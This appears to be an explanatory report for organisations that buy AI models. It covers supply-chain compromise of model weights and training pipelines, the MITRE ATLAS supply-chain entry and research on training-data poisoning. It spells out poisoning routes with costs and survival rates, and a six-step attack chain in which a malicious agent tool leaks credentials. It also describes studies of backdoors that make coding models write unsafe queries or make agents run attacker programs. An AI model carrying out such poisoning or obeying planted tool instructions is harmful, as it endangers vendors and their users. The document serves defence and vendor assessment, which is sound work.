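# Supply-chain compromise of AI model weights and training pipelines, and how buyers can assess vendors for it

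## How a frontier model is built and where outsiders touch it

A supply-chain compromise of an AI model is an attack that reaches the model through data, software, computing hardware or hired labour that its developer gets from others. The main thing at risk is a very large set of numbers called weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training, an algorithm shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and they are stored in files that a person can copy, edit or replace.

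The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people that turn raw text into a released model. A frontier vendor, a company that trains and sells access to one of the most capable models, controls only part of its pipeline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies of seven other countries, divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The guidance also links the AI supply chain to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The buyer, an organisation that uses the vendor's model in its own work, is at the end of the chain.

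Poisoning means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present.

Suppose an attacker publishes a batch of code files that end up in the training data of a model that writes code. In each file, a comment containing an invented phrase, such as "ledger build 7", appears above a database query that inserts a user's text directly into the command. The rest of the training data contains safe versions of the same query. After training, the model writes safe queries unless a customer's file contains the phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase sees only safe queries. When the phrase is present, the model writes the unsafe version, and anyone who can type into the finished program's search box may be able to read the whole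 database.

The trigger can be a pattern rather than a specific phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on hidden changes to AI systems, describes a coding model that inserts bugs when it detects naming styles peculiar to American federal contractors. It also describes backdoors that need two conditions at once, which lets an attacker choose a second condition that never arises in the vendor's own lab.

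### From raw text to a running service

Claude Opus 5, which the American company Anthropic released in July 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic published a summary of the model's training data and a long account of its testing.

Building a frontier model starts with collecting data. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Some came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and AI models. Anthropic's own crawler collected more between March 2024 and July 2026. The company also used licensed collections, private datasets from third parties it does not name, printed texts, conversations from users who gave permission, and text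 generated by other AI models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists similar sources and discloses that some of the generated text came from other companies' models.

Anyone who can edit a public web page or post code online can put text in front of a crawler without breaking into anything. But as Banerjee and Aarne point out, an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives the vendor's filters or has the intended effect. A data supplier, or an intruder in its systems, has more control because the vendor has already agreed to use the supplier's files. Suppliers also change their data for innocent reasons. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a supplier can alter how it cleans its data without issuing a new version number, and the change then enters the training set unless the vendor recorded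 the state of the source at the time.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns this material into a base model with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own these chips, and others rent them from cloud companies. The cloud company controls the physical machines and often the storage, so a rogue administrator there could in principle change data or weights on disk. Every calculation also passes through the chip maker's drivers and firmware, the low-level software that makes the chips work.

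The hardware runs a great deal of open-source software, which volunteers and other companies maintain. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 projects covering everything from data collection to serving, including PyTorch, the framework many developers use to write training code. The 48 projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, for a total of 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The set isn't any vendor's actual inventory, so these figures only indicate scale. A single malicious package can be enough to compromise a model, because code that runs inside a training job has that job's permissions, which may include reading the training data and writing to the weights. In early 2026, attackers distributed a malicious release of LiteLLM, one such open-source package, though they used it to steal passwords and keys.

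To turn a base model into a usable assistant, the vendor trains it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. This stage is called post-training. The vendor fine-tunes the model on worked examples of good answers. It also has people compare the model's answers, then adjusts the weights towards the kind they prefer. A third kind of material is reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic check that rewards success. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading labs now train, and cite a 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

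Outsiders produce much of this material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that workers from "data work platforms" choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. *Humans in the machine*, from the news site bianet, names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that recruit these workers to write prompts and grade outputs. The Information reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. A buyer that uses two rival vendors to spread risk may therefore still depend on one contractor firm.

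A rater can consistently prefer answers with some hidden flaw. A labelling firm, or someone who has broken into it, can edit a batch before delivery, and the author of a practice task can write a check that rewards the wrong behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attacks at this stage mostly need insider access, because the data is private, and they suspect that vendors vet it less strictly than web text. But insiders include contractors, and thousands of people who work on the data may never be on the vendor's payroll. Members of the public also have a small opportunity to influence training. Attackers could prompt a model to give bad answers and then reward it with a "thumbs up", and Anthropic's data summary confirms that conversations with such feedback may go into training.

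Throughout training, the vendor saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anyone with write access to where they are stored can swap in a different one. Developers record the model's error at each save, so crude damage, such as random noise in the weights, shows up as a sudden jump in error. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces a checkpoint with it.

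Developers use evaluations to decide which checkpoint customers get. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 during training and ran most of the tests itself, with some help from outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside testers don't need to change the weights. The weak point is the testing software, some of which is open source, because anyone who corrupts it could give a bad checkpoint good scores and let it through.

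Before release, engineers usually change the model's form again by converting it to a format suited to particular chips. They may also quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that this produces a new file with different numerical behaviour under the same name. The file used to serve customers can therefore differ from the one that passed the tests, and the conversion tools, which also often come from outside, had write access to every weight in it.

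In the last stage, serving, computers load the weights and answer requests. An attacker may not need to alter the model at this stage, because routing rules decide which version of it receives a given request, and a person who can edit those rules can quietly send customers to another version. The filters around a model also affect how it behaves for customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products share identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Outside clouds can serve models too. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service as well as its own systems. When a developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, the model is called open-weight, and a model hub such as Hugging Face becomes the distributor. An intruder at the hub could replace the genuine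 file, and an impostor could upload a tampered copy under a similar name.

### Stealing weights and altering them

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping something secret, from integrity, which means keeping data, code or weights free of unauthorised changes. Theft of weights breaches confidentiality: the vendor loses a very expensive asset, and the thief can run the model without the vendor's safeguards, but the buyer's copy works as before. An attacker who alters the weights, or the data or code used to produce them, breaches integrity and can change the buyer's model without needing to copy anything out of the vendor's systems.

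Confidentiality and integrity call for different defences. A strict limit on how much data can leave a computing cluster slows down a thief, but it doesn't stop someone from using an engineer's stolen password to edit a training file. Banerjee and Aarne contend that confidentiality has received more attention, since the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing theft of weights and they know of no equivalent for integrity. A buyer should therefore ask which of the two a vendor means by a promise to "protect model weights". The buyer should also ask which one the vendor's SOC 2 report covers. This is the accountant's report on security controls that many buyers request.

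An alteration to a model's weights spreads widely because a vendor typically serves one set of weights to many customers. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional case set in 2028. In it, Chinese intelligence officers who have spent years breaking into American software one target at a time poison a single popular coding model. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies then install the flawed code it writes themselves. The bugs are rare enough to pass for the ordinary mistakes of AI-written software. The vendor discovers the poisoning nine months later, when nobody can tell which code is safe.

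The scenario is hypothetical, but the reasons for the long delay are real. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights, the way a programmer can read suspicious software to see what it does. There is also no clean original to compare the weights against. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines yield different weights, because tiny differences in timing and rounding build up over millions of steps. A rerun that fails to match therefore doesn't show that the original was altered. An altered model also keeps running and returns plausible answers at normal speed, which is all that most monitoring measures.

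Ordinary performance tests will probably reveal an attack that makes the model worse at everything, and Banerjee and Aarne think repeated questioning would expose a general political slant. A backdoor is much harder to catch because the model behaves normally except in the one situation the attacker chose.

### Three kinds of buyer

How much of this a buyer can check depends on how it gets the model.

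Many organisations call the vendor's API, the interface through which their software sends text to the vendor's machines and receives an answer. These buyers can test the model's behaviour freely and log every exchange. They can also read whatever the vendor publishes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds is limited for most of the advanced models. They cannot see the weights, the training data or the serving system, and they cannot independently confirm which file produced an answer. Test results also become outdated. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 84%, then only 51% three months later, although OpenAI had published no list of what it changed in between. Even when a vendor offers a fixed version, the buyer must trust the vendor that the weights behind the name have stayed the same.

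A company that buys a finished product with someone else's model inside, such as a customer-service chatbot, is a step further from the training pipeline. It may not know whose model it is using, or whether the product's maker has recently switched models. The maker has added its own instructions, filters and document search, so a strange answer could come from any of these or from the model itself. The buyer can test the product as a whole and ask the maker which model and version it uses. It can often learn little beyond that, because the maker is usually an API customer itself and cannot see the training pipeline either.

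Buyers who download an open-weight model can inspect the most because they have the file itself. They can scan the package for malicious code, study the model's internal activity, and test a fixed version for months. They can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the publisher posted. A match shows that the file arrived as published, but it cannot reveal a backdoor planted during training, because that backdoor is already in the published file. Like other buyers, they usually cannot see the training data. They also take on work a vendor would otherwise do, including converting and serving the model, along with the risk from the open-source software that work requires. If the publisher later discovers a backdoor, it cannot recall the copies, so each buyer has to learn of the problem and replace its own.

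## The MITRE ATLAS entry on AI supply-chain compromise

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a catalogue that gives standard names and numbers to attacks on AI systems, including the supply-chain attacks outlined above. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page on the trade site CyberDefenders, MITRE built the catalogue with Microsoft and other contributors, released it in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021.

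MITRE arranges ATLAS by attackers' goals, which it calls tactics, such as Initial Access (getting into a system) and Persistence (keeping a foothold there). A technique is a way of achieving one of these goals, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. Each technique has an ID and a maturity label, which grades the evidence that the attack works. MITRE also links techniques to mitigations (defences) and case studies.

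A case study is either an incident, in which someone attacked a system, or an exercise, in which researchers showed that they could attack one. PromptRiskDB's *AI Software*, a third-party copy of one sub-technique, lists two incidents and three exercises. The incidents are a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch in 2022 and destructive code that an intruder added to an Amazon coding assistant in 2025. In one of the exercises, researchers hid instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants.

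### Versions, counts and an old name

Published counts of ATLAS's contents differ, partly because it grows quickly. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021), and 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, with case studies numbered up to CS0067 (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2020).

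Secondary pages about ATLAS fall behind its releases. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* page gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0. The training body EC-Council gives 170 techniques, probably because it counts techniques and sub-techniques together. Anyone quoting a count should also give the ATLAS release it refers to.

The supply-chain entry was previously called "ML (machine learning) Supply Chain Compromise", and SnailSploit's *supply chain attacks* page still uses that name. The name probably changed in April 2025. CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern* file, a copy of the catalogue from November 2024, has the "ML" names, and several of MITRE's records with "AI" wording are dated 9 April 2025. The ID, AML.T0010, has stayed the same, so it is safer to use than the name in a contract or questionnaire.

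### AML.T0010 and its six sub-techniques

MITRE defines AI Supply Chain Compromise as gaining access to a system through the parts of the supply chain unique to AI, and lists it under Initial Access. The table shows its six sub-techniques as of the July 2026 release, with the mitigations MITRE links directly to each.

| Sub-technique | What it covers | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
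| Hardware (.000) | Tampering with the supply of chips and devices that run models | Feasible | None |
| AI Software (.001) | Malicious or hijacked frameworks, tools and the packages they depend on | Realized | Code signing, ensembles, red-teaming |
| Data (.002) | Corrupted public datasets, and labels altered at an outside labelling service | Realized | Access controls, data sanitising, checksums, dataset provenance, red-teaming |
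| Model (.003) | Downloaded models that carry malware or altered behaviour | Realized | Access controls, ensembles, model validation, code signing, serving from the cloud, red-teaming |
| Container Registry (.004) | Overwriting a stored software image that people and automated systems fetch by name | Demonstrated | None |
| AI Agent Tool (.005) | Malicious add-ons that connect an AI agent to other services | Realized | Red-teaming |

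A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model. An attacker who overwrites the image in the registry can therefore swap the model too, and the vendor's own release system will fetch the replacement.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions such as searching files or sending email. MITRE added the agent-tool sub-technique in March 2026. Thousands of these tools are publicly available as MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services in a standard way. MITRE notes that attackers have already used a poisoned one to steal private data. One bad tool can do a lot of damage because it can steer the agent into misusing its other tools.

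MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to finish the attack. For example, a malicious package on an engineer's laptop doesn't change a model until the attacker also gets permission to write to the training data or the weights. Someone must also supply the trigger for a backdoor. A vendor that restricts what any one account can change has a second chance to stop an attack that got past its suppliers.

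The Model sub-technique describes an organisation that downloads an open model and usually fine-tunes it. None of the entry's six sub-techniques describes a company that calls a closed model through an API, although that company also depends on a model it didn't build. MITRE comes closest in a separate technique, AI Model Inference API Access, where it notes that systems relying on the same model share its vulnerabilities.

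### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised simulated attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by label to help them prioritise.

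The labels record whether something has happened, and one incident is enough for "Realized". They don't measure how often it happens or how likely it is to happen to a particular vendor. A low label is weak reassurance where attackers have good reason to stay hidden. For example, hardware is only "Feasible", but an intelligence agency that had tampered with a shipment of chips would be unlikely to disclose it.

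A label can also cover several different attacks, so "Realized" on the Model sub-technique doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have planted hidden behaviour in the weights of models that companies use. MITRE's more detailed entries label Embed Malware, which means putting malicious code in a model file, as "Realized", but Poison AI Model, which means changing the weights to alter behaviour, only as "Demonstrated". The incident attached to the parent entry in PromptRiskDB's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* also concerns malware, in files on Hugging Face. The catalogue therefore has good evidence of attackers using model files to break into computers, but much less of attackers using altered weights to mislead a model's users.

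MITRE ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning as "Realized", but some of the incidents in the catalogue are very different from poisoning a frontier vendor's training run. For example, in 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abuse by sending it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

### How far the mitigations help

MITRE links four mitigations to the parent entry:

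- **Verify AI Artifacts** means checking each file's cryptographic checksum, or hash, which exposes a later swap but not a file that was already bad when its publisher released it.
- **AI Bill of Materials** (AI-BOM) means keeping a full list of the models, datasets and software that went into a system. Its main value comes after someone discovers a bad component, because the vendor can then find out quickly whether it used it. A list can't reveal that a trusted dataset contains poison nobody has noticed.
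- **Generative AI Guardrails** are filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. MITRE's reason for listing them here is that they can detect harmful code in the output. A code scanner might well catch the unsafe database query in the "ledger build 7" example, since that is a familiar kind of flaw. A subtler bug would have a better chance of getting through, and the model would still be poisoned either way.
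- **AI Red Team** means that testers feed controlled untrusted software, data, models and agent tools through the organisation's real acquisition and deployment paths, then fix whatever let them through.

The red-team exercise is probably the most informative of the four controls for a vendor, because it tests whether the other three work in practice. MITRE added it in July 2026, and PromptRiskDB's May copy of the entry lists only the other three. But the exercise only shows how the vendor handles attacks the testers thought of, and most buyers can't run it on a vendor's pipeline themselves.

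The mitigations on the sub-techniques are more specific but vary in usefulness. For data, MITRE recommends recording where each dataset came from and every change to it, which would help an investigator trace a poisoned batch to its supplier. For models, it recommends testing that they don't respond to backdoor triggers, which is hard to do when the tester doesn't know the trigger. It also recommends ensembles, in which several different models vote on an answer, but it now limits this advice to predictive AI, such as image classifiers, so it is little use to a company buying a chatbot or coding model.

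ATLAS lists no mitigations specifically for hardware or container registries. Some of the parent entry's four mitigations still apply, such as using a checksum to expose a swapped container image, but none would help much against a tampered chip. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, doesn't fill the gap. It links defences to attacks through the digital objects an attack touches, such as files and accounts, but its copy of the *AI Supply Chain Compromise* entry doesn't list any yet.

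### Following one attack across the catalogue

AML.T0010 covers how a compromised component enters a system. MITRE lists the attacker's earlier and later steps under other techniques, three of which matter most here.

*Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts* (AML.T0115) covers the preparatory step in which an attacker posts a poisoned dataset, model or agent tool where victims will find it. MITRE created this entry on 31 July 2026. It incorporates an older entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104), which no longer appears in the main catalogue.

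Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) covers changes to examples, labels or user feedback. MITRE notes that poisoned data can come through a supplier, or an intruder can add it after breaking into the pipeline.

Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) covers altered weights, embedded malware and changes to the model's architecture. Since July, it has also covered changes to the templates that come in the model file and assemble the text sent to the model. An attacker who edits a template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights.

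Suppose an attacker wants a vendor's coding model to write the unsafe database query whenever it sees "ledger build 7". The attack could go like this:

1. The attacker publishes a harmless tool that helps coding agents look up data formats. Once the vendor's engineers rely on it, the attacker releases a malicious update. Publishing that update is AML.T0115, under the tactic Resource Development. The switch from good to bad is a separate technique, MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* (AML.T0109), which exploits the fact that companies often examine a component most closely when they first adopt it.
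2. An engineer's agent loads the update. This is the AI Agent Tool sub-technique, AML.T0010.005, and the attacker now has Initial Access.
3. Instructions hidden in the tool make the agent send out a password stored in its settings. MITRE calls this Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083).
4. The attacker uses the password to log in to the vendor's data store, which is Valid Accounts (AML.T0012). This is the secondary access the attack needs.
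5. The attacker adds files containing the phrase and the unsafe query to a fine-tuning dataset. This is AML.T0020, under Persistence, because the effect can outlast the attacker's access.
6. The vendor trains on the dataset and releases the model. The result is Poison AI Model, AML.T0018.000.

The first four steps are mostly an ordinary intrusion, which a good security team could catch with ordinary methods, such as noticing a login from an unfamiliar place. After the fifth step, the attacker no longer needs access. A checksum on the finished weights would match because the vendor itself made the poisoned file. Access controls on the dataset might have prevented the edit, and a reliable change history might expose it if the attacker couldn't rewrite that too.

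A vendor that looked up only AML.T0010 would find the second step but miss most of the others. The customers could search their own systems and find no sign of a break-in.

### What the entry is good for

The entry's most obvious use is as a shared vocabulary. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) assessment that teams without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. "Supply-chain attack" could mean a stolen password or a poisoned dataset, whereas AML.T0010.002 means compromised data specifically.

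The catalogue also helps with threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance who might attack a system and how. A team can take each sub-technique, ask which of its suppliers an attacker could exploit, and follow the links to what the attacker would do next. Buyers can use the same list to ask vendors more precise questions. "How would you detect altered labels from a contractor?" is harder to answer with a general assurance than "Is your training data secure?"

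ATLAS doesn't give the likelihood of any attack, so a buyer can't use it to decide whether to worry more about chips or contractors. Under MITRE's red-team guidance, each organisation ranks attacks by likelihood and severity and defines its own success criteria. The guidance outlines what to test but gives no detailed procedure for, say, planting poisoned records in a dataset, and doesn't specify how many missed records would count as a failure. MITRE has begun to write attack scenarios that organisations can run against their own systems, but the early ones that Cunningham and Dotter mention involve malicious prompts sent to chatbots.

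The consultancy Rubinlake's page *MITRE ATLAS* points out that the catalogue isn't by itself a complete control framework, testing method or compliance programme. A vendor can truthfully claim to have mapped its defences to ATLAS whether it has run realistic attacks on its pipeline or only filled in a spreadsheet. A buyer who hears that claim should ask which techniques the vendor has tested, when, and which attacks succeeded.

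## Poisoning the training data

A phrase like "ledger build 7" can become a trigger because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. If the invented phrase appears a few hundred times in the training data and the unsafe query follows it every time, the model learns to write that query after the phrase. The clean data contains no counterexamples because the phrase never appears there. The model still learns from the clean data to write safe queries everywhere else.

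Poisoning barely changes a model's ordinary performance. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared a poisoned model with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. Benign examples in the training data also keep a backdoor hidden. In *SilentCall*'s fine-tuning experiments (2026), the backdoor stayed conditional on its trigger only when benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones.

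Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew with the poisoned share of the data, roughly as a power law. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to control a meaningful fraction of its training data, while a backdoor may need far less.

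### Where the poison gets in

Posting on public web pages is the cheapest route, but most of what an attacker posts never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text left in website comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Instead of posting anything, they swapped their own text into saved copies of the pages and ran those through the tools behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

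3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set must try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments survive, so about 6,300 attempts would be enough. Automated posting software could make either number of attempts, though sites may block bots, and a frontier vendor's crawler and filters may differ from the public ones. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found them useless to an attacker because the crawler doesn't save their text.

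Shared datasets offer an attacker more certainty. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten image datasets that list web addresses with captions or labels but don't include the images. Each user downloads the images later, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. The paper calls this split-view poisoning. It calculates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, one of the ten, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in any one of them.

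Their second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from scheduled copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's official snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edit even after they remove it from the live site. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

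Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. The 2023 work showed that an attacker could get chosen material into a dataset, but not how much would survive a vendor's filters or how much a large language model must be trained on before it learns a backdoor. Graf and colleagues have since estimated how much survives filtering in one pipeline.

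Contractors who write or label examples for post-training can influence the model much more directly, and a fine-tuning dataset may hold thousands of examples rather than trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the firms that supply this data, though they add that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of web poisoning. An outsider can also break into such a firm, as happened at Mercor (see the next section).

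A contractor who rates a model's answers can influence the model without writing any text for it to copy. The vendor usually trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, then trains the main model to score well with it. If a few raters choose the harmful answer whenever the question contains a certain phrase, the second model can learn to reward harmful answers to questions with that phrase. Souly and colleagues cite Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr's 2023 demonstration of this kind of attack.

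Vendors also use AI models as judges, and these can pass on preferences that nobody intended. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge instructed to love a particular animal scored a student model's lists of numbers or invented words. The student became slightly more likely to favour that animal, although it received only scores from the judge. This preference is harmless, but a vendor that checks only the text of its training data would find no trace of it.

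The last way to poison training data is through model-generated text, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use for training. Whoever controls the generating model, or the instructions it received, has some control over what the new model learns. The section on subliminal learning below describes the extent of that control.

### The October 2025 study

Earlier experiments generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. A simple attack that made the model produce nonsense worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

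Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

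The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest ones, but this gave them no visible protection.

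A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, that attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

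The threshold does change with other settings. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights, the number of examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because later clean examples gradually erased the link.

### A fixed share against a fixed number

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In a training set of *D* tokens, an attack that needs 0.1% of the data requires 0.001 × *D* ÷ 1,680 documents, and the documents in an attack that needs 250 make up 420,000 ÷ *D* of the data.

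| Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 40 billion tokens (2B model) | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 140 billion tokens (7B model) | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (illustration) | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

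An attacker who must poison a fixed share of the training data needs almost 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the larger model requires no extra work, and a bigger crawl gives the attacker more places to post them.

The last row is calculated from the minimum number of training tokens that Anthropic disclosed for Claude Opus 5 and is not an experimental result. No model in the study trained on more than 260 billion tokens, under 3% of that minimum.

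*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation for why dilution protects so little. It analyses a network with a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. If the network can learn new features, it builds a detector for the trigger, and the trigger's strength must grow only as the poisoned share raised to the power −1/4, compared with −1/2 if it can't. So when the poisoned share falls 10,000-fold, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger rather than 100 times. The trigger must still get stronger, and one neuron is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows how a network that learns features can pick up a very rare signal.

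### What the 250-document result leaves open

Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues say they don't know whether complex behaviour needs more data, or whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A small simulation of safety training made the backdoors in some of their poisoned models much weaker, and in some cases nearly removed them. (A later section covers the evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training.) *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

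The best evidence so far on complex behaviour comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them further into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One version of the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on a real machine without the attacker doing anything.

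When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The most effective poisoned documents contained the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix. They included no conversations in which an agent obeyed the rule, so a filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would miss them.

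Hu and colleagues then cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger, and success fell to 1.4% of prompts. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. A useful attack therefore probably needs much more poison than a nuisance attack. But the 1.4% comes from a single training run. And because the training set stayed at 100 billion tokens, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

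Fine-tuning studies from 2026 differ on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *SilentCall* reports 161 runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls. Success depended on the number, as in the 2025 study, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share mattered for a subtler attack, which gives a model a hidden fondness for a person, country or religion. In that study, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible reason for the difference is that a trigger is absent from the clean data, while a general attitude has to compete with everything else the model learns about how to answer.

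The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept under 15%.

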